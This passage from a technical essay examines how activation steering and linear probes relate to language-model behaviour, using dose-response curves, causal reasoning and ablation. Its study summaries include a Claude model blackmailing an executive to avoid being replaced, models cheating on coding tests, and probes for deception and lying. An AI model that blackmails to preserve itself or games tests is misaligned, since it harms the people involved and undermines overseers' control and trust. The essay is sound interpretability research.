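where $\bar M(\alpha)$ is the average of $M$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token's probability rises only while its $M$ is above this average. The average itself keeps rising with $\alpha$, because its derivative is the variance of $M$. It eventually passes every value of $M$ except the highest, which it only approaches. The tokens with the highest $M$ therefore rise throughout, those with the lowest fall throughout, and every other token rises to a single peak and then falls.

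Suppose a prompt ends with "I feel", and the model can continue with "fine", "annoyed" or "furious". Their probabilities before steering are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their values of $M$ along an anger direction are 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength | "fine" | "annoyed" | "furious" | "annoyed" or "furious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2.25 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 66.1% |
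| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

"Annoyed" becomes more likely as long as the average of $M$ is below 1. The average reaches 1 when "fine" and "furious" are equally likely. "Annoyed" peaks at that point, with a probability of 32% at a strength of about 2.25, and falls to 6% by a strength of 5. The combined probability of the two angry words rises throughout, so an evaluator who counted only "annoyed" would wrongly report that strong steering towards anger makes the model less angry.

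The strength at which "annoyed" peaks depends on the prompt, so a strength that is ideal for one prompt can be too high for another. If the starting probabilities were 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, "annoyed" would peak at 47% at a strength of only 0.80 and fall to 29% by 2.25.

### From single tokens to behaviors

In the simplified model, every token belongs to one concept. Tokens of the target concept have a positive $M$, and all others have an $M$ of zero or less. The odds of the target concept are

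$$\frac{\sum_{z\in T} p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z\notin T} p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}},$$

where $T$ is the set of its tokens. As $\alpha$ rises, the numerator grows and the denominator never does, so the concept's total probability always rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that it follows an S-shaped curve.

This result relies on the strong assumptions that each context contains tokens from only one concept and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Deception is not a fixed set of words, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that steering towards deception will make it steadily more common.

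Real language models also have a normalization step that rescales the activations before they become logits. If the push is 100 times as long as the original activations, the activations change the direction of the sum by less than one degree, and rescaling removes the difference in length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that when the evaluator steers every token, the logits approach values that depend only on the steering direction as the push grows, so the next-token probabilities become nearly the same for every prompt. The evaluator therefore can't use the behavior rate at an extreme strength to predict how the model responds to a particular prompt.

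Text quality suffers at lower strengths too. In the simplified model, the increase in cross-entropy on ordinary text is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$ near zero, so halving a small strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept appear most often while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

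They tested the theory on 11 models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, and on 12 concepts that included joy, evil and lying. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most of the tokens they plotted rose and then fell, as predicted, while a few kept rising. The loss on a million tokens of web text was lowest near zero steering strength, rose in both directions, and leveled off at high strengths.

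The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is weaker. At each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. Most curves had roughly the predicted shape, but early layers and harder concepts such as lying gave messier results. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely next token and the output degenerated. The judge counted the concept as present if any related word appeared, even in nonsensical text, so a high rate of detection doesn't mean the responses were usable.

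Labelling errors by the judge caused one of the irregular curves. As steering towards evil grew stronger in Gemma 3 1B, the measured rate of evil responses rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from responses that contained words such as "cold" and "sad" and that the judge had wrongly labelled evil. Adding examples of such near misses to the judge's instructions removed most of it.

### Curves that are nearly straight

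Some steering curves are close to linear. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models. They steered each model along each direction and scored its answers to a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and value, the score rose with steering strength and a straight line explained at least 90% of its variance.

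Part of this regularity may come from how Yu and colleagues chose the layer for each model. They picked the one with the best dose-response curve, which favors layers where steering works smoothly. A good linear fit can also hide a dip, just as a high correlation can.

The slopes varied widely even though Yu and colleagues measured steering strength relative to the size of the activations. For Mistral-7B, the slope was 0.13 in the base model and 2.62 in the version trained to follow instructions. The same steering strength may therefore have a different effect after a model is updated.

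People's ratings of a model's behavior can also rise steadily with steering strength. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) trained a direction that made Llama-3.1-70B friendlier and more personal. When 297 people rated how much the model sought a relationship, their ratings rose linearly across five strengths from −1 to 1, with no significant trend in coherence. GPT-4.1 also rated 100 other models for the same behavior. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28, so the strongest setting was well beyond typical behavior.

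In a four-week trial with 2,028 people, participants found the model most engaging and likeable at moderate steering strengths, and their attachment to it also peaked there. Steering along a single direction can therefore change the model's behavior linearly while users' reactions to it rise and then fall.

### Curves that bend or collapse

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and imitations of public figures. They used strengths from 1 to 20, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The target trait usually became more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength, then faded. A minority of behaviors, mainly to do with formatting, kept improving with stronger steering.

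Coherence and relevance fell steadily as steering strength increased, approaching zero at the highest strengths. The traits may therefore have faded because the text no longer expressed anything, rather than because it moved towards the opposite trait. The strength at which a trait peaked also depended on how much data was used to compute the direction. For a vegan persona, directions computed from more examples worked at higher strengths than those computed from few.

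Yap found three kinds of curve in one model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. The model worked as an agent on 50 tasks and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap built directions for five traits from linear probes. These are the results for two of them, with actions and questions averaged over the tasks:

| Strength | Autonomy: questions | Autonomy: actions | Autonomy: tasks with neither | Tool use: actions | Tool use: tasks with neither |
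|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Steering towards autonomy made the agent act more until, at a strength of 5, it stopped doing anything. Steering towards deference produced a similar curve. Yap describes a sudden transition for eagerness to use tools. Moderate steering increased the share of tasks in which the agent neither acted nor asked a question, but stronger steering sharply reduced it. Steering along the persistence and risk-taking directions suppressed questions without replacing them with actions.

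The shape of the tool-use curve depends on which outcome is measured. As steering strength increases, the average number of actions keeps rising, while the share of tasks with neither actions nor questions rises and then falls. Yap's main measure, Cohen's $d$, divides the change in the average by the spread between tasks. It rises from 0.32 to 0.63, then falls to 0.39 because the number of actions varied much more from task to task at the highest strength.

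A more serious problem is that Yap's measure of autonomy counts a task as autonomous if the agent asks no questions, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. This probably helps explain why the directions for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects on this measure. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly control one tendency to act independently, but part of that pattern could come from agents that had stopped working.

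A behavior can also become rarer because a more extreme one replaces it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study by Sofroniew and colleagues, describes a test on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model, playing an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

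The steering curve reverses if the measured outcome is blackmail, but it may rise throughout if the outcome is any harmful use of the affair, much as "annoyed" was replaced by "furious" in the three-word example. Steering towards "desperate" also increased blackmail, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering can backfire on many prompts even when the average curve rises. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they calculated the logit of the answer that showed the behavior minus the logit of the other answer, then fitted a straight line to this difference across the strengths. A positive slope meant that steering worked as intended.

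Slopes varied widely within every set, and in several sets almost half the questions had negative slopes. Averaging can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average slope is 1, which looks like a modest success.

The answer labels explained some of the variation. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but the models were still easier to steer towards A in some sets and towards B in others.

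Tan and colleagues read the logits directly, so sampling noise did not cause these negative slopes. An evaluator who samples responses has to allow for it. If steering raises a prompt's true rate from 50% to 60%, and the evaluator samples 20 responses at each strength, the measured rate will fall about one time in five. Some prompts will therefore seem to move the wrong way even if steering raises the true rate for all of them. The evaluator can draw more samples for those prompts to find out which reversals are real.

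### Potency and efficacy

In pharmacology, a drug is more potent if a smaller dose gives half its full effect, and its efficacy is the size of that full effect. Pinto applies this distinction to steering, but measures efficacy separately by whether the output is still coherent.

The effect at one strength can't separate the two. Suppose the effect of a direction is

$$E(\alpha) = E_{\max}\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+m},$$

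where $E_{\max}$ is the full effect and $m$ is the strength that gives half of it. One direction has a full effect of 40 percentage points and a midpoint of 1, and another has a full effect of 80 points and a midpoint of 3. At a strength of 1, both raise the behavior rate by 20 points. At a strength of 9, they raise it by 36 and 60 points. An evaluator who tested only a strength of 1 would think them equally good.

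Pinto found a similar problem when using directions that induced or suppressed refusals to steer the same models in chat and as agents. For Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint for inducing refusals rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 as an agent, so the agent needed about 21% more steering. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 33.0 to 20.6, so the agent needed about 37% less. But the ratio of the effect on the agent to the effect in chat was 1.00 for Llama at a strength of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen at a strength of 53. Both strengths were well above the midpoints, where the curves had probably flattened and hidden the differences in potency.

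The ratio also changed with strength. For Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, so steering could seem to work far worse or slightly better on the agent. In all five curve pairs that Pinto could score, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others.

Finding the midpoint also requires checking that the output is coherent. When Pinto induced refusals in OLMo-2-7B working as an agent, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30, then fell to −0.005 at 43 as the output broke down. An S-shaped curve fitted to all the points mainly followed this collapse and put the midpoint at 37.1. That made the agent's midpoint 20.4 higher than the chat model's, but it was 3.6 lower when measured as the strength at which the effect actually crossed 0.5. Pinto excluded this case from the conclusions.

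### When a good probe steers poorly

We might expect a direction that predicts a behavior well to steer it well too, and Sofroniew and colleagues found strong agreement between prediction and steering for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating calculated from its wins and losses. They then measured how strongly each emotion direction was active when the model read about an activity. Activation of the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" direction correlated at −0.74.

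Next, they steered half the activities along each direction, at a strength of half the average length of the activations. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the original correlation between activation and rating. This is good evidence that the probes predicted which emotions would steer preferences and in which direction. But the experiment used only one strength, so we can't infer the shape of the curves from it.

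Other measures of a direction's quality are less clearly related to how well steering works. Across their 50 behaviors, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. But Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering was more reliable when the two groups were better separated along the direction. Braun's measure accounts for the spread within each group, which a plain distance does not. The studies also used different tasks. Braun had Llama 2 choose between two answers on 36 datasets, while Bas and Novak judged free text.

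Yap gives the clearest example of a direction that predicts but does not steer as expected. Probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks, both reading the same layer, explained 79.2% and 79.5% of the variance in the labels on held-out examples. Steering with the tool-use direction increased the number of actions, but steering with the risk direction did not increase it at any strength. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the risk probe was not just a weaker version of the tool-use probe.

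Steering with the risk direction changed the agent's behavior, although Yap calls the direction causally inert. The agent asked the user fewer questions, and in Yap's summary, 70% of tasks had no action or question, compared with 38% without steering. At a strength of 3, the tool-use push was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations by Yap's measure, and the risk direction was almost as long as the tool-use direction. None of the 35 steered conditions used a random direction, so the effect could be specific to the risk direction or could follow from any push of that size. Repeating the test with random directions of the same length, and with smaller pushes, would help distinguish these explanations.

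## What the curves say about cause

An observed curve shows how often the behavior occurs among responses that happened to score $s$. A steering curve, plotted against the score, shows how often it occurs when an evaluator pushes the score to $s$. In symbols, these are

$$r_{\text{obs}}(s) = \Pr(\text{behavior} \mid \text{score}=s), \qquad r_{\text{set}}(s) = \Pr(\text{behavior} \mid \operatorname{do}(\text{score}=s)),$$

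where "do" means that someone set the score instead of selecting cases that already had it. An operator who only wants to flag bad responses needs the first rate. The claim that a probe has found a causal feature, one the model uses to produce the behavior, depends on the second.

### Observed and set rates

The two rates can move in opposite directions. In the earlier invented example with two groups of prompts, the behavior occurred in 9.6% of low-scoring cases and 45.2% of high-scoring ones, because most high scores came from the group where it was common anyway. Writing $z$ for the group,

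$$r_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_z \Pr(\text{behavior}\mid s,z)\Pr(z\mid s), \qquad r_{\text{set}}(s)=\sum_z \Pr(\text{behavior}\mid s,z)\Pr(z).$$

The observed rate weights each group by its share of the cases with that score, while the set rate weights it by its share of all cases. Each group supplies half the prompts, so setting every score to low would give a rate of 32% (the average of 4% and 60%), and setting every score to high would give 26% (the average of 2% and 50%). From low to high scores, the observed rate rises by about 36 points, while the set rate falls by six.

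This calculation assumes that the group is the only influence on both the score and the behavior, but real data usually have others that nobody has recorded. Steering avoids this problem because the evaluator runs the same prompts at every strength, so the mix of prompts can't change with the score.

But steering is ambiguous too, because many different activations have the same score. A push along the probe's weights and a push along a difference of means can both raise the raw score by 2 but change the rest of the activations, and the behavior, differently. The behavior rate measured when steering sets the score therefore applies only to the kind of push used, and a report should give that push's direction, layer and tokens.

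### Hill on dose and response

Epidemiologists reasoned from observed curves long before anyone probed a language model. Austin Bradford Hill's *The Environment and Disease* (1965) lists nine things to consider when judging whether an exposure causes a disease it is associated with. One is the biological gradient, or dose-response curve. Among doctors, annual deaths from lung cancer rose from 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers to 0.57 in those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

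He also wrote that the case for cause would have been "weakened, though not necessarily destroyed", if light smokers had died more often than heavy ones, because a causal explanation would then need a more complicated relationship between dose and disease. A dip in a probe's observed curve should weaken the case for cause about as much, without ruling it out.

Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, explains why a dip in the curve does not rule out causation. Each change from one dose to another has its own causal effect, so a curve with five levels has four separate steps. A dip between the top two bins counts against a theory that predicts a rise at every step, but the feature could still raise the behavior at lower scores. Confounding may also affect only some of the steps. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* (2015) calls a monotonic curve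 an overly simple picture of most causal relationships.

A steady rise can also have a non-causal explanation. The rate of Down syndrome rises with birth order, for example, mainly because later children tend to have older mothers.

Two of Hill's other considerations apply to probes. The first is timing. A cause has to come before its effect, but a probe that reads the last token of a response may be detecting the consequences of a lie the model has already told. The second is experiment, which Hill thought could provide the strongest support for causation. He could appeal to experiments only occasionally, but someone with access to a model's activations can run one in an afternoon, so there is little reason to rest a causal claim about a probe on the shape of its observed curve alone.

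### Reading the curves together

The table assumes that the evaluator has ruled out noise and measured both curves over the same range of scores.

| Observed curve | Steering curve | What the pair supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | The score predicts the behavior, and the push can change it | The push works through a correlated direction that the model uses instead |
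| Rising | Bent | The push can change the behavior at some strengths | Strong pushes break the text or replace the behavior with another form |
| Rising | Flat | The score predicts the behavior | A confound produces the observed rise, or the push was too weak, too late or at the wrong layer |
| Bent | Rising | The push can change the behavior, and something else varies among high-scoring cases | The push works through a correlated direction, and the probe reads a confound |
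| Bent | Bent | The behavior may really peak at a middling score, if both curves turn at the same place | The two bends have separate causes, such as mislabelled cases and broken text |
| Bent | Flat | The score predicts the behavior in part of its range | The probe reads a confound, or the steering test missed a real effect |

The most reassuring case is when both curves rise. Anthropic reports a rough example from a programming task whose requirements Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meet honestly. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its cheating solution passed the tests. Across similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The rise within one transcript would be weak evidence on its own, but the steering result makes a causal role much more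 plausible.

When the observed curve bends but the steering curve rises, a change in the mix of prompts can often explain the difference. The high-scoring cases may include harmless role-play, as in the earlier example, while steering keeps the prompts fixed, so the mix stays the same.

A curve can also bend when the direction is causal. The mildest case is saturation, since a behavior that already occurs in 98% of responses can become almost no more common. Saturation alone produces a plateau, though noise can make a plateau look like a dip. Strong steering can also make the text incoherent or replace one form of the behavior with another. For example, strong steering toward anger led the model to expose the affair instead of using it for blackmail.

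Interactions between features are harder to spot. Suppose that a deception feature adds 20 percentage points to the rate of deception at middling scores and 30 points at high scores, on top of a base rate of 30%. A separate caution feature subtracts 50 points whenever it is active. If caution is active in 10% of the middling cases and 60% of the high ones, the observed rates are

$$30+20-0.1\times 50 = 45\%, \qquad 30+30-0.6\times 50 = 30\%.$$

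The observed rate falls by 15 points even though the deception feature has a larger effect at high scores. Among cases with the same level of caution, the rate would rise with the score. The steering curve might also bend if a strong push along the deception direction made later layers activate caution.

### When the score predicts and steering fails

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) gives a good example of a rising observed curve and a flat steering curve. Walsh and Barkett studied the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks depending on whether earlier gains and losses are still open or settled. They computed a difference-of-means direction for Gemma 3 4B from 756 pairs of prompts, and it separated open from settled outcomes on new prompts. They then asked the model to choose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

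Without controls, the score seemed to predict the wager, which rose by 84 francs for each standard deviation increase in the score. With controls for features of the prompt, such as its subject and the amount of money involved, the rise was only 5 francs and no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the gap in score was almost uncorrelated with the gap in wager (a correlation of 0.07).

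The steering results were consistent with the controlled result. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when Walsh and Barkett steered towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they steered the other way. If the direction controlled risk-taking, steering the opposite way should have had the opposite effect.

However, the model's wagers did not follow the human pattern even without steering. The model may therefore represent whether an outcome is settled and use that information elsewhere, but not to set wagers. In a further test, the model classified an outcome as settled 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% when steered one way along the direction, and 12.0% when steered the other way. An error had duplicated the instructions in some of those prompts, so this is only weak evidence that the direction affects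 behavior other than wagering.

When steering does change behavior, comparison with random directions helps show whether the probe's direction is responsible. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and had it continue from there. Gemma-2-9B sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. Linear probes predicted error-following with an AUROC of up to 0.78. Jia and Mu then steered along an error-following direction from a layer-21 probe, in 11,556 generations that included controls. None of 726 cases that had ignored the error changed to another type, and nearly all the error-following cases still followed it. Steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering along four random ones.

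Steering with a combination of eight directions changed 14 of 57 error-following cases (24.6%, 95% interval 15% to 37%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction. This suggests that the curve for one direction can be flat when an effect is spread over several. Steering with eight random directions at the same total strength would show how much of the gain comes from the probe. There were too few self-corrected cases to draw a conclusion about them.

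An unchanged average can also hide many individual changes that cancel out. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these failures, and none reliably improved its accuracy. The main targeted method changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of −2.8 to 2.4.

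In the three conditions Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers. It was strong enough to affect the model, but it did not reduce errors overall. How much steering helped a case was also unrelated to how strongly the probe flagged it (a correlation of −0.002).

Timing may be part of the explanation. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted the failures with 54.4% accuracy, where chance is 50%, so most of the signal appeared while the model was answering. The main probe read the last token of the finished response, after the mistake had happened. Adding that probe's direction earlier may not affect whatever produces the mistake.

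The score was still useful as a warning. A related probe, trained to predict whether an answer was correct, had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions. Answering only the 60% of questions with the most favorable scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

### Why a rising steering curve is not proof

Suppose the model produces the behavior using a unit direction $u$, and the probe's unit direction $w$ has a cosine of 0.3 with it. Most of $w$ then lies along other directions, perhaps including a confound. A push of length 10 along $w$ still moves the activations by 3 along $u$. If the behavior depends only on $u$, steering along $w$ produces a smooth, rising curve, but the evaluator needs more than three times the strength needed when steering along $u$ for the same effect.

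Using random directions as controls doesn't solve this problem. They overlap with $u$ far less than $w$ does, so $w$ would have a much larger effect whether or not the model normally uses it.

A better control uses a direction for each suspected confound. The evaluator can subtract from $w$ its component along that direction and steer with what remains. If the effect disappears, it probably came from the confound. If it persists at a similar strength in score units, that explanation is less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic took a similar precaution. They found the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text and removed those components from their emotion directions. Their main findings also held without this step.

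Large pushes need the most caution, because even a small overlap with $u$ then has a large effect. If an effect appears only at scores the model never reaches on its own, it is weak evidence about how the model produces the behavior in ordinary use.

### Removing the direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to produce a behavior. Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to produce it. For a direction $w$ of length 1, ablation subtracts the component of each token's activations that lies along it:

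$$h \leftarrow h - (w\cdot h)\,w.$$

This is steering with a different strength for every token, $\alpha = -(w\cdot h)$. Afterwards every token has the same raw score, $b$, so the later layers can't use differences in the score at that layer. If those differences produce the behavior, cases that would have scored high should now show it less often. A score of $b$ may be unusual, so the evaluator should also try setting the component to its average value instead of zero.

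Ablation is more sensitive than steering to a poorly aligned direction. If $c$ is the cosine between $w$ and the direction $u$ that the model uses, a push along $w$ has a fraction $c$ of its effect along $u$. To see what ablation does, write the activations as $x$ along $u$ and $y$ along the rest of $w$. After ablation, the component along $u$ is

$$(1-c^2)\,x - c\sqrt{1-c^2}\;y.$$

With $c = 0.3$, 91% of $x$ remains. The second term can make the behavior more common. If $x$ is 2 and $y$ is −5, the component along $u$ rises from 2 to about 3.25. A direction can therefore detect a behavior through a confound and steer it through a small overlap, even though removing the direction leaves the behavior intact or makes it more common.

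A 2026 forum study compared using a direction to detect a behavior, to steer it, and to suppress it by ablation. The study tested difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions on four pairings of model and behavior. Steering curves were monotonic in every case, but ablation did not always reduce the behavior.

| Model and behavior | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic-regression direction |
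|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Did not reduce it at three of four checkpoints |

Neither method of finding a direction was consistently better. The study's proposed explanation for Gemma-2 was a confound, such as formality or sentence length, that differed between the two classes and also varied a lot within each. To reduce it, the study removed the direction along which examples of the same class varied most, then recomputed the difference of means. Ablating the new direction lowered refusals by 17 points, whereas ablating the old one had raised them by 3. The cosine between the two directions was 0.54.

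This check is promising because it requires no extra labels. If removing the largest within-class variation changes the direction a lot, the original may contain a confound. But the largest variation could also be part of the behavior, and the correction slightly weakened the direction for Llama-3 refusals. The study's rule is to use the corrected direction when its cosine with the original is below 0.80, which gave a direction that silenced the behavior in 17 of 22 tests. The 0.80 cutoff was chosen using those same tests, so the rule still needs to be tested on new data.

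The study is also small, covering only two behaviors. Its summary reports an AUROC of at least 0.91, but it lists 0.49 for the difference-of-means direction on Mistral-7B. That direction apparently failed to detect refusals at all, so its failure to suppress them is not evidence that a direction can detect a behavior without causing it.

When ablating a direction doesn't change the behavior, a common explanation is that other components restored the information. Later layers may recompute it from earlier tokens, or a second direction may carry a copy. To test this, the evaluator can ablate the direction at every layer and then fit a new probe to later activations. If the new probe still predicts the behavior well, the information either survived the ablation or was restored. In that case, the result shows that the ablated direction isn't necessary for the behavior, but the model may still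 have been using it before the ablation.

A successful ablation can be ambiguous too. When Liu removed the medical failure direction at one layer, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while removing each of ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. The failure direction apparently carries something the model needs. Liu gives two explanations that fit equally well. The failure signal may share a direction with the computation that answers the question, or the direction itself may be necessary for correct reasoning. Ten random directions are also too few for a firm conclusion. Even if removing the failure direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of the random ones, this would happen by chance one time in eleven.

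Evidence about subtracting a cheating probe's direction is weaker. In a small experiment posted on a forum, Gemma-2-2B was on its eighth attempt at a coding task and could fake a passing result. Steering from one end of an emotion direction to the other raised cheating from 4% to 44%. Subtracting a direction that predicted cheating changed the average rate by 0 points according to one judge and −9 according to another. With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point effect in any one of them. The judges also disagreed about how often the unmodified model cheated in the same condition, with estimates of 80% and 33%.

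Steering and subtraction used different directions at different layers, so the contrast between their results cannot be attributed to the methods alone. A related probe that read the prompt had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 within the conditions it was trained on but about 0.5 on new ones. It had probably learned to recognize the condition instead of an intention to cheat, and a similar problem may explain the failure.

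The steering result didn't generalize well either. In a second scenario with a different way to cheat, the cheating rate was 46% without steering. Strong steering along the same emotion direction lowered it to 0% one way and 8% the other.

### Which parts of a probe matter

A probe's direction can mix features that the model uses with features that only help the probe predict. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true or false. A truth probe distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's entire direction changed the model's answer to 18.1% of the statements, so the direction as a whole had a causal effect.

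They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is active with strength $f_i$, the probe's score is approximately

$$w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would have given fewer than one.

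They called the features near the top of both lists "shared". These are the results of removing 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model | 5.4% | 0.06 |
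| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The shared features changed twice as many answers as the features most aligned with the probe, while shifting the probe's score less than a third as much. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what the model uses. The probe still contains useful information, because features chosen for their contribution to the score, which takes into account how active they are, changed nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction (first row).

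Removing 54 shared features changed 27% of answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing random features changed 1.0%. Shared features had the larger effect in both tests, but the held-out result is a better guide to the size of the difference.

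The changes also don't show that the features control whether the model lies. In one test of 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the model did not become more truthful. The test shows only that the features influenced which word the model chose.

The ablation curve also bent. The share of changed answers rose to 31% with 96 shared features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The model gave clear answers throughout. The lowest-ranked features pushed its choice in the opposite direction from the top ones, so removing them canceled much of the earlier effect. An evaluator who tested only the full set would have badly underestimated the effect of the top features.

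All these results come from one model and one layer. Tiwari and colleagues left out a logistic-regression probe because its most important features depended on the penalty on large weights. The top 30 features under no penalty and the top 30 under the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 (the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either). A researcher could therefore infer different causes from two probes that are almost equally accurate.

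### What each claim needs

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how the result will be used. Höfler highlights Hill's view that the standard should rise with the harm a wrong causal conclusion could do. An operator who uses a score only to send responses for review needs it to predict well on real traffic. Someone who plans to remove a direction from a deployed model needs much stronger evidence, including evidence about what else the removal will change.

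The claims below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The score separates cases with the behavior from cases without it | A high AUROC on cases not used to build the probe, both pooled and within groups |
| The behavior rises with the score | An observed curve without a dip larger than noise, and enough cases at the top to detect one |
| The score tracks the behavior and not a known confound | The same result on data where the confound varies independently of the behavior |
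| A push along the direction can change the behavior | A steering curve in both directions, with coherent text and larger effects than random pushes of the same length |
| The direction influences the behavior in ordinary use | A steering effect within the normal range of scores, which remains after removal of suspected confounds from the direction |
| The model uses the direction to produce the behavior | All of the steering evidence, plus an ablation that reduces the behavior more than random ablations do and leaves unrelated abilities largely intact |
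| The model depends mainly on this direction | An ablation that removes most of the behavior across several kinds of prompt, with no sign that other components restore it |
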